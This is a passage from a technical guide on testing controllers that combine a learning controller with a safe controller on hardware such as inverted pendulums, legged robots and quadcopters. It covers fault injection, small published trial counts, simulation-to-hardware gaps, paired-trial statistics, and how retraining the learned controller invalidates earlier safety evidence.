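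Smaller sensor faults are more informative. Testers can use software between the sensor and the controller to add an offset, extra noise, a delay or a short dropout, and increase it until the closest approach reaches an agreed limit. They can then compare the error the real system tolerates with the error allowed for in the switching limits. They should also misalign the sensor itself at least once, because a fault added in software does not test the wiring or the code that reads the sensor.

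Jagtap and colleagues give the most systematic example of computing faults. Their learning controller, switch and safe controller all run on one inexpensive processor, so a frozen operating system stops all three. A hardware timer, called a watchdog, should receive a signal in every 50 ms control cycle. If none arrives, it restarts the whole computer from read-only memory. The restart takes up to 250 ms, during which the motors hold their last command.

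A command must therefore be safe for one cycle if the computer keeps running and for 300 ms if it does not. The switch accepts a command from the learning controller only if three conditions hold, where $I$ is the set of states from which the safe controller can always find another suitable command:

1. After 50 ms, the state is in $I$.
2. After 300 ms under the same command, the state is in $I$.
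3. The state stays within the safety limits for the whole 300 ms.

Jagtap and colleagues injected seven types of fault. Three affected the learning controller, which sent no output, sent the maximum voltage in the wrong direction, or ran with degraded timing. The other four affected the computer: a task used too much processor time, a task blocked the serial port to the motors, the operating system froze, or the computer rebooted. The plant stayed safe under all seven, and the computer restarted only after the four computer faults. The paper doesn't give the number of trials for any fault.

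The experiments used two plants, an inverted pendulum and a bench-mounted helicopter with three axes of movement, whose fans must not hit the surface below. The helicopter and the pendulum's control computer were real, but a second computer simulated the pendulum's rod. The simulated rod is unusually easy to balance because its equations give a growth rate of 1 per second, equivalent to a rod almost 10 metres long, and a drive that can accelerate at up to four times gravity. In 300 ms, an error in the predicted $z$ grows by a factor of 1.35 on this pendulum and by 3.8 on the half-metre rod. The pendulum experiment therefore tests the restart mechanism but provides little evidence that a real laboratory pendulum would survive a restart.

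The paper's assumptions suggest further tests. It assumes that no second fault stops the computer in the first 250 ms after a restart, and a tester can inject one then to see how quickly control of the plant is lost. It also assumes that the motors hold their last command while the computer is down. Jagtap and colleagues mention that the processor's output pins may send invalid signals during a restart, and that a separate chip can prevent this. Recording the motor current during a restart would show whether the chip does so. They also assume that the hardware is reliable, so their seven faults include no broken sensor or motor.

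### Trial counts in published hardware studies

Published hardware tests usually cover only part of this sequence, and some are demonstrations without a count. In *Passive Reinforcement Learning with Optimal Control for Safe Convergence in Cyber–physical Systems* (2026), Piccinelli, Meli and colleagues pushed the pole of a small real cart-pole while two controllers took turns. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained a four-legged robot with a separate recovery controller that took over when a fall was near.

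| Study | Real plant | Faults or disturbances | Stated amount of testing | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* | Rotary pendulum | A push | One hand-over shown, no count | None in the hand-over shown |
| Jagtap and colleagues | Bench helicopter | Seven injected faults | No count | None reported |
| Piccinelli and colleagues | Cart-pole | Repeated pushes | Plotted runs, no count | One push from which the pole did not return upright |
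| Yang and colleagues | Legged robot | A controller in training | 115 minutes | Fewer than five falls |

In the hand-over shown, someone pushed the real rotary pendulum hard enough for its state to cross the limit, and the safe controller brought it back. The network was not faulty. An evolutionary algorithm had trained it in simulation, running 50 candidates for each of 250 generations, and its commands were probably helping to balance the pendulum at the time. The test shows that the switch works on real hardware, but a network that pushed the wrong way would use up more of the margin before the safe controller's first command. The 10,000 timing measurements described earlier are the best-documented part of the experiment, but they concern delay rather than recovery.

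Piccinelli and colleagues reverse the usual arrangement. Their learned controller brings the pole up when it is far from upright, and a classical LQR controller (LQG without the state estimator) takes over near the upright position. They limit the learned controller with an energy budget, which they call a virtual tank. The motor's work draws on the tank, and if the tank is empty, the force drops to zero.

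In the main run, someone pushed the pole several times between 12 and 30 seconds, and the two controllers kept it upright through the earlier pushes. The push at 30 seconds was larger and emptied the tank, so the force went to zero and the pole did not return upright. Piccinelli and colleagues still describe the system as safe because they define safety as bounded energy. This run is a failure by the pendulum study's definition, which requires that the rod not drop. The tank protects the machine much as a rail switch does, and a report on such a test should record separately whether the machine was protected and whether the pole stayed upright.

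The legged robot has the most complete record of the four. *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) reports exactly four falls, all in one task.

| Task | Training time | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| Walking with little energy | 45 minutes | 0 |
| Walking with the feet close together | 29 minutes | 0 |
| Balancing on two legs | 28 minutes | 4 |

These times add up to 102 minutes, and the paper does not explain the difference from 115. Averaged over 115 minutes, the robot fell about twice an hour. On two legs it fell almost nine times an hour, although the recovery controller was in charge for 82.5% of the time steps at first and 67.5% at the end. The 74 minutes of walking without a fall are compatible with a rate of up to 2.4 falls an hour. The average over all three tasks is therefore a poor guide to the fall rate in any one of them.

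Yang and colleagues set the robot's switching limits with a method like the faulty-controller step above. They started from calculated limits, then let a random controller move the real robot and adjusted the limits until they prevented falls. Any falls during this adjustment would be in addition to the four falls already mentioned. They also compared a learned recovery controller with a conventional one on the robot, and the conventional one worked better. They suggest this was because it had fewer adjustable parameters and so depended less on details of the simulation.

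### The simulation-to-hardware gap

Because of the simulation-to-hardware gap, a controller that works in every simulated run can fail within seconds on real equipment. Xu and Tran (2025) demonstrated this on a laboratory pendulum in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*. They trained two neural networks of the same design, one on a simplified linear model and the other on a detailed model of their own equipment. Both learned to balance the rod in simulation. They then recorded five runs of each network on the real pendulum, without a safe controller or a switch.

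| Run with the network from the linear model | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | The rod fell within 5 seconds |
| 2 | The cart left the track after about 4 seconds |
| 3 and 4 | The rod stayed up for more than 40 seconds, but the cart shook constantly |
| 5 | The cart left the track after almost 30 seconds |

Three of the five runs failed, although nobody touched the rod. The network from the detailed model stabilised the pendulum and recovered from taps that tilted the rod by up to about 14 degrees. It recovered more slowly from clockwise taps than from anticlockwise ones, which is a good reason to test releases on both sides.

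The counts alone are weak evidence that the second network is better. If both networks were equally reliable and three of the ten runs failed, all three failures would occur with the first network by chance one time in 12. The description of the second network implies that it had five runs without a failure, which is compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. The recorded motion is more convincing, because the first network shook the cart even in the runs where it did not fail.

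A more detailed simulation did not clearly predict these failures. When Xu and Tran ran the first network on the detailed model from an ordinary starting position, it balanced the rod with nearly the same motion as on the linear model. The only warning was that the cart swung slightly beyond its 20 cm limit. The first network's small margin became obvious when they simulated 80,979 starting states on the detailed model, many of them far from upright. The first network succeeded from about 20% of these states and the second from 57%. (The percentages depend on how they chose the states, so only the comparison matters.)

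Xu and Tran suspect that cart friction, which the linear model leaves out, was a major cause. The model also treats the rod as if all its mass were at its centre. With their parameters, this makes the simulated rod fall about 15% faster than the real one. If the cart is clamped and the rod starts at rest with a lean of 2 degrees, the linear model predicts a lean of 15 degrees after half a second, and the detailed model predicts 11. A single free fall at the start of the test sequence would reveal an error of this size.

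The consequences of using the wrong model depend on which part of the tandem controller relies on it. If the first network were the learning controller, its poor balancing would cause frequent hand-overs but no failures, provided the safe controller worked. The danger is greater if the designer used the same linear model for the safe controller or the switching limits. This would matter if anyone moved the pendulum study's LQG controller to a real cart.

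### Pairing simulated and real trials

Testers can run a few hundred hand-overs on a real machine and millions in simulation. To combine the results, they pair each real trial with a simulated one under the same conditions and use the pairs to correct the average of the larger simulated set.

Let $Y_i$ be the result of real trial $i$, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and let $X_i$ be the result of its simulated partner. The partner starts from the measured state at the hand-over, with the same fault and the same delay. Starting it earlier would not work well, because the simulated and real plants would already have drifted apart by the time of the hand-over. With $n$ pairs and $N$ further simulated trials $\tilde X_j$, the corrected estimate is

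$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde X_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-X_i).$$

The first term is the simulated average, and the second is the average difference between reality and simulation. The estimate is correct on average even if the simulator is poor, as long as the paired trials and the further simulated ones come from the same mix of conditions. Its variance is

$$\frac{\sigma_X^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_{Y-X}^2}{n},$$

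where $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of the simulated results and $\sigma_{Y-X}^2$ that of the differences. With a large $N$, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the differences. If the real and simulated results vary equally, pairing helps only when their correlation is above 0.5. With a correlation of 0.9, it does the work of five times as many real trials.

Suppose a team tests an early version of the tandem controller under severe faults. In 100 pairs of trials, both the real and the simulated pendulum fail 13 times, only the real one fails 7 times, and only the simulated one fails twice. The real failure rate is 20% and the simulated rate is 15%, so the correction is 5 percentage points. If 14% of 10,000 further simulated trials fail, the corrected estimate is 19%, with a 95% interval of plus or minus about 6 points. The real trials alone give 20%, plus or minus 8 points, and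 it would take about 180 of them to match the precision of the corrected estimate.

The benefit disappears when neither set contains a failure, which is the result teams hope for. Suppose 50 real trials, their 50 simulated partners and a million further simulated trials are all free of failures. Every difference is then zero, so the corrected estimate and its calculated variance are also zero. A naive interval would have zero width and imply that the real machine never fails, even after only five pairs. The interval is misleading because the variance is estimated from pairs that happen to agree. If the real machine failed in 2% of hand-overs and the simulation in none, 50 pairs would still all agree 36% of the time.

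An exact calculation avoids this error. A real failure either has a simulated partner that also fails or one that does not, and therefore

$$P(\text{real failure})\le P(\text{simulated failure})+P(\text{real failure, simulated success}).$$

The million simulated trials bound the first term at about 3 in a million. Only the 50 pairs provide evidence about the second term, which consists of the failures that the simulation misses. None of the pairs showed such a failure, so the upper bound on the second term is 5.8% at 95% confidence. More simulation cannot reduce this bound, because it would miss the same failures. The 50 real trials alone also give a bound of 5.8%, and the combined bound is slightly higher because the two terms have to share the 5% chance of error.

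### Comparing predicted and measured margins

Even when a hand-over succeeds, testers can measure how close the plant came to the safety limit and compare that distance with the simulation's prediction. Fifty pairs of hardware and simulated runs without a failure then give 50 measurements of the difference between simulation and hardware, rather than just a count of zero failures.

Suppose the measured peak of $z$ exceeds the predicted one by 0.7 degrees on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a standard tolerance calculation for 50 measurements gives 95% confidence that the error stays below about 2.6 degrees in 999 of 1,000 hand-overs. The highest predicted peak, for a full push in the wrong direction and a 20 ms delay, was about 15 degrees. With the error added, the peak is still below 18 degrees, and the rod is lost only at 23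 degrees. A test that only counted failures would need 2,995 hand-overs without one to support a failure probability below 1 in 1,000.

This large reduction comes from the assumption about the shape of the error distribution. Without it, the 50 measurements show only that a new error will exceed the largest one so far with a probability of at most 5.8%, which is the familiar bound. The assumption is reasonable when errors come from many small causes, such as friction, sensor noise and slightly wrong masses, but not when the safe controller usually starts after 20 ms and occasionally after 100 ms. The error from such a late start does not belong to the same distribution as the others. Because 50 ordinary hand-overs may not include a late start, the thousands of forced hand-overs with the harmless learning controller are a better way to look for one.

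The pattern of the errors can also show which trials to run next. If the error grows with the speed at which the plant crosses the limit, an average over gentle hand-overs understates the error in violent ones, and the testers need more trials at high speed. If the error differs between left and right, the cause may be a tilted rail or a misaligned sensor. If it grows during the day, the motor may be losing force as it warms up.

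Testers will use these measurements to improve the simulator. The same trials then can't serve as an independent check, because the simulator has been adjusted to fit them. Testers should therefore leave some of the real hand-overs out of the adjustment, preferably whole days or whole types of fault, because trials from the same day tend to resemble each other.

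## Keeping the evidence valid while the controller learns

Hardware tests examine the learning controller as it was when tested, and further learning soon changes it. In the pendulum study, the genetic algorithm creates about 95 new networks in each of its 500 generations. Requiring each network to complete 2,995 hand-overs without a failure would take more than 140 million hand-overs per optimisation. Most of the evidence therefore has to concern the parts of the tandem controller that stay the same.

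### Which evidence expires

Every update to the learning controller invalidates its own test record, including how well it balances the rod, how often it forces a hand-over, and how fast the plant is moving when it does. Better performance does not guarantee that a later version is at least as safe as an earlier one. In the genetic algorithm of Sazonov and colleagues, for example, the population improves on average without becoming safer.

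Evidence about the safe controller, the switching limits and the delay can remain valid after an update if testers gathered it against the worst possible learning controller. Limits calculated for the motor pushing at full force in the wrong direction hold for any network that drives the same motor. Recoveries from gentle hand-overs do not show that the safe controller can recover after a harsher network, and delays measured on an idle computer do not apply to a busier one.

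### How an update can still cause a failure

A new version may reach difficult states more often. Suppose testers sort hand-overs into classes, for example by how fast the rod is falling when it crosses the limit. If class $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of all hand-overs and recovery from it fails with probability $q_i$, the failure probability per hand-over is $q=\sum_i w_iq_i$. An update can change the shares even if every $q_i$ stays the same. If no class's share grows by more than a factor $M$, then

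$$q_{new}\le M\,q_{old}.$$

For example, suppose a team records 3,000 hand-overs without a failure, and the rod was falling fast in 100 of them. The upper confidence bound is 0.1% per hand-over. If the rod is falling fast in half of the new version's hand-overs, $M$ is 15 and the bound rises to 1.5%. If the new version reaches a class that the old one never reached, the old record provides no bound.

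The pendulum study's optimised networks improved control but also moved the cart and rod faster than the safe controller did, so better control does not necessarily make hand-overs gentler.

An update can also wear out the motor, which both controllers share. Bang-bang networks like those in the pendulum study heat a motor and strain its gears. The half-metre rod on a 4 m/s² cart had a switching limit of 12 degrees for $z$, the combination of lean and falling speed. That limit has to drop to about 10 degrees if the motor loses a tenth of its force, and to about 8 if it loses a fifth.

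Finally, a larger network or a training program on the same computer can delay the safe controller. If the delay on this pendulum doubles from 20 to 40 ms, the limit again has to drop from 12 degrees to about 8. Separate processors reduce this risk. *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025), which describes a tandem design for robots, recommends running the learning controller on a graphics processor and the safe controller on the main processor.

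### What to monitor and when to test again

Testers should keep logging the delay, the closest approach to failure and the speed at the limit for every hand-over. They should also log the motor's force and temperature, the number of hand-overs per hour, and the share of time in which the safe controller is in charge. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Learning Machine*, call this share the activation ratio. On their simulated cart-pole, the ratio fell almost to zero after about 15 training episodes.

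A falling ratio usually means that the learning controller is improving, but a switch that no longer works would also lower it. When hand-overs are rare, testers also have fewer chances to notice a slow computer or a weak motor. They can schedule harmless hand-overs during quiet balancing. One every ten minutes gives about 1,000 a week, enough to detect a change in the delay. To check the motor, they can occasionally release the plant from a state near the limits.

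New speed records at hand-over can help testers recognise a harsher version. If the old version made $n$ independent hand-overs and nothing has changed, the probability that any of the next $m$ sets a new record is $m/(n+m)$. After 1,000 hand-overs, the probability of a new record within the next ten is about 1%, so a record that soon is a good reason to stop and investigate.

| Change | Evidence that expires | What to repeat |
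|---|---|---|
| New weights only | Accuracy, hand-over rate, speed at the limits | Compare the first hand-overs with the tested range |
| Larger network or new software | Also the measured delay | Forced hand-overs under full computing load |
| New training algorithm | Also the expected mix of hand-overs | Simulated search with the new algorithm, then supervised hand-overs |
| Speed, delay or motor force outside its tested range | Any limit or recovery test that relied on that range | Releases near the limits, after correcting the limits |
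| Wider limits or a new safe controller | All evidence about recovery | The proof, the simulated search and the full hardware sequence |
| New task, load or surroundings | Limits and disturbance bounds | The calculation of the limits first, then the affected tests |

### A new task for the pendulum

The last row applies even if the network's weights stay the same. Sazonov, Klinkhachorn and Klein's 2003 paper, *Hybrid LQG-Neural Controller for Inverted Pendulum System*, combined one of the optimised networks with the LQG controller for regular use. The LQG controller handled large movements, and the network took over once the pendulum had settled near its target.

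To set the switching limits, they observed each controller balancing the simulated pendulum for 1,000 seconds and chose ranges that contained 99% of the observed values. They then compared the combined controller with the LQG controller in 100-second runs. In two of the four tasks, the target position followed a square wave with an amplitude of 15 cm.

| Task | Cart error, LQG alone | Cart error, combined | Rod error, LQG alone | Rod error, combined |
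|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing from near the centre | 0.014 m | 0.0064 m | 0.72° | 0.56° |
| Balancing from 15 cm off-centre | 0.019 m | 0.016 m | 0.75° | 0.62° |
| Slow square wave (0.05 Hz) | 0.077 m | 0.095 m | 1.55° | 2.29° |
| Fast square wave (0.5 Hz) | 0.20 m | 0.20 m | 4.03° | 4.03° |

Compared with the LQG controller alone, the combined controller more than halved the cart error in simple balancing but increased it by 23% on the slow square wave. On the fast wave, the pendulum never settled long enough for the network to take over, so the results were identical. Sazonov and colleagues suggest that frequent switching between coarsely defined regions caused the poor result on the slow wave. The 99% rule may have contributed. If it applied to each of the four variables separately, the state could be outside the box up to 4% of the time even in normal balancing.

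The study measured accuracy and did not count failures or hand-overs. But the new task affects safety, because the limits move with the target. Suppose the rail ends 50 cm from the centre and the rod has an equivalent length of half a metre. In the worst corner of the original box, the combination $q$ from the rail calculation was 42 cm, and recovery is impossible once it reaches 50 cm. Moving the target 15 cm towards the end of the rail raises $q$ to 57 cm, so from that corner no motor could keep the rod from falling without running the cart into the end of the rail. A designer who gives the pendulum a new task therefore has to recalculate the limits, even if the old ones never led to a failure.

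### Using the learned controller alone

A record of failure-free training in tandem isn't evidence that the learned controller is safe on its own. If a tandem controller runs for 1,000 hours with one hand-over an hour and no failures, the tandem's failure rate is below about 3 per 1,000 hours at 95% confidence. But without the safe controller, the rod might have fallen at each of the 1,000 hand-overs. Nobody can tell whether the network would have recovered from any of those states, because the switch always intervened.

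Even a version of the learning controller that no longer triggers hand-overs to the safe controller has learned only inside the limits. Sazonov and colleagues state that their network "cannot be used outside of that region", and a knock can suddenly push the pendulum outside it. Removing the safe controller therefore creates a new system, which needs its own tests from states outside the old limits.

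### Learning on the real machine

Lui Sha, one of the developers of Simplex, and several colleagues have worked on tandem controllers that keep learning on a real robot. Their learning controllers use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a neural network by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes the first design, in which the motor command is the sum of the network's output and a fixed linear feedback command.

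When the state reaches the switching limit, the safe controller takes over for a set number of steps. The program replaces the network's commands in the training data with commands that would have reproduced the safe controller's actions, so the network can learn how to recover. Phan and colleagues found that a pendulum network trained only on such replacements could not run alone, so a network trained with them needs a separate test with the safe controller switched off.

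The safe controller is unusual because it computes a new control law for the plant's current state. It linearises the plant's equations around the measured state $s$ and chooses a target $\chi s$ between that state and the operating point, with $\chi$ between 0 and 1. A solver then searches for feedback gains and a Lyapunov ellipsoid around this target that keep the whole recovery within the safety limits. How fast the Lyapunov function must fall determines how long the safe controller stays active.

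The guarantee assumes a known bound on the difference between the real plant and the linearised model. Cao and colleagues also assume that the computer, mechanical parts, sensors and operating system work correctly. Mao and colleagues add a program that estimates the model error during operation and issues a correcting command if the error exceeds its bound. They also set the switching limits inside the safety limits to leave room for delays. Their guarantee then covers the whole period when the safe controller is in charge and the return to the region where learning can resume.

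When a safe controller adapts to each situation, test results are harder to reuse because the next hand-over may use untested gains. Past recoveries are evidence about the method that computes the gains, so testers should run the solver for states across the whole switching boundary and count how often it returns no solution or returns one late. Cai and colleagues report that their solver usually takes 10 to 40 ms. They run it continuously on the latest state so that recent gains are ready at a hand-over. They found a MATLAB solver more consistent than the Python one, but used Python on the robot because exchanging data with MATLAB would have added delay.

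### Results with the adaptive safe controller

Cao and colleagues compared their adaptive design with tandem controllers whose safe controller was fixed. They used a simulated cart-pole with friction outside the range of the network's earlier training and random disturbances on its commands. From both starting states shown, only the adaptive design stayed within the safety limits. The fixed designs were versions of the adaptive design with some functions disabled, so they may not represent the best possible competitors.

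Mao and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a simulated four-legged robot on uneven, icy ground. The robot fell under one tandem controller with a fixed safe controller and hit an obstacle under another. It finished the course in 55.5 seconds with the adaptive safe controller alone, and in 45.3 seconds with the adaptive safe controller and the learning controller together. They list only one result per design, too few to estimate failure rates, but the comparison shows how new ground can invalidate evidence about a fixed safe controller.

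The experiments on real four-legged robots were short. Cai and colleagues trained a network in simulation to walk at 0.6 m/s, then let it keep learning on the robot at 0.35 m/s for 20 episodes of 15 seconds. The robot broke its safety limits without the safe controller, but stayed within them in the five episodes they plotted with it. Even if all 20 episodes had no violations, five minutes of walking is compatible with a rate of up to 36 violations an hour.

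In later tests, Cao and colleagues kicked the robot, pushed it from the side and dropped a payload of about 4 pounds onto its back. They also included a fault that interrupts the computer's service. The robot coped with the combinations shown in their videos, but they do not report how many trials they ran. The theorem assumes that the operating system works, so it does not cover the interruption, and the videos are the only evidence that the robot stays safe during one.

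Both teams also tested what the network had learned by switching off the safe controller. After 20 episodes, the real robot walked safely without it. If this was a single episode, a network that fails most of the time could have passed by luck. The simulated cart-pole provides more evidence, because Cao and colleagues started it from ten random states and it stayed within the safety limits each time. That result is still compatible with a failure probability of up to 26%.

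### Updating the safe region from recoveries

The designs above change the safe controller's gains, but a system can also use the results of its recoveries to move the switching limits. Zhou, Oguz and colleagues (2020), in *A General Framework to Increase Safety of Learning Algorithms for Dynamical Systems*, developed such a method for machines whose recoverable set is too hard to compute. It divides the state space of a simplified model, which has fewer variables, into cells. Each cell has three values that add up to 1: the belief that recovery will succeed, the belief that it will fail, and the remaining uncertainty.

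After $n$ recoveries from a cell, $n_s$ of them successful, the data alone give the belief

$$b=\frac{n_s}{n}(1-\sigma),\qquad \sigma=c_1e^{-c_2(n-1)},$$

where the uncertainty $\sigma$ shrinks as results accumulate and the designer chooses $c_1$ and $c_2$. The program combines this belief with the one from the simplified model, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. In one example, a belief of 0.80 falls to 0.59 after one success and one failure. The program then trains a function on the recovery results and these beliefs to estimate the probability of recovery from any state. The safe controller takes over when the estimate falls to a threshold.

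Zhou and colleagues tested the method on a small quadcopter that was learning to fly. In simulation, 25% of recoveries succeeded when the switch responded to low altitude alone. With the method, the success rate was 53% for a threshold of 0.2, 77% for 0.5 and 91% for 0.8. The highest threshold also restricted the learning controller most and could reduce its final performance.

With a threshold of 0.5, 89% of recoveries on the real quadcopter succeeded. The region grew until recoveries began to fail, and those failures marked its boundary. The simplified model used only the roll and pitch rates, which could not distinguish some safe states from unsafe ones. Zhou and colleagues state that their method suits only applications that can tolerate a reasonable number of failures.

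About one failed recovery in nine is far too many for a tandem controller meant to prevent failures. The method also accepts new states on little evidence. Zhou and colleagues describe settings under which three successful recoveries change a cell's label from unsafe to safe, but three successes are compatible with a failure probability of 63%. A laboratory could still use the method on a pendulum with padded bars, where failures do little damage, then fix the limits well inside the region the method finds and test those limits separately.

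Narrowing the limits is easier to justify than widening them, because a proof that every state in the larger region is recoverable also covers the smaller one. However, the learning controller may cause more hand-overs under the narrower limits.

### When an earlier record may count

A failure-free record from an earlier version can count towards the evidence for a new version if the safe controller, limits, hardware and task are the same and monitoring shows no drift. Because the mix of hand-overs may change, $n$ old hand-overs count as $n/M$ new ones, where $M$ is the factor from above. If no class of hand-over becomes more than twice as common, $M = 2$ and a record of 3,000 hand-overs counts as 1,500. The new version then needs about 1,500 more failure-free hand-overs to support a failure limit of 1 in 1,000.

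This calculation works only if the classes are narrow enough that the chance of recovery within a class doesn't depend on the learning controller. The team also has to estimate $M$ from simulation or from the new version's first hand-overs, and a small sample could miss a rare class that has become more common.

Testers can avoid estimating $M$ by spreading the original tests evenly over all classes. With ten classes, each makes up a tenth of the tests, so no learning controller can increase any class's share more than tenfold. About 30,000 hand-overs without a failure then support a limit of 1 in 1,000 for every future version that stays within those classes. This takes ten times as many tests as a single version would need, but the testers don't have to repeat them after each update.

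Complete training runs can also be evidence about the next run of the same procedure. If the 50 test runs by Sazonov and colleagues were complete optimisations, they are evidence about a 51st run with the same algorithm, settings and plant, even though that run will create different networks. They are not evidence about a run with a different learning algorithm.

Engineers who want to use the old record more freely, for example as prior confidence in conservative Bayesian inference, have to justify the belief that the new version is no more dangerous than the old one. Better average performance is not enough to justify that belief. If they cannot justify it, they can return to a saved copy of the old network, whose record still applies if the motor has not worn out in the meantime.
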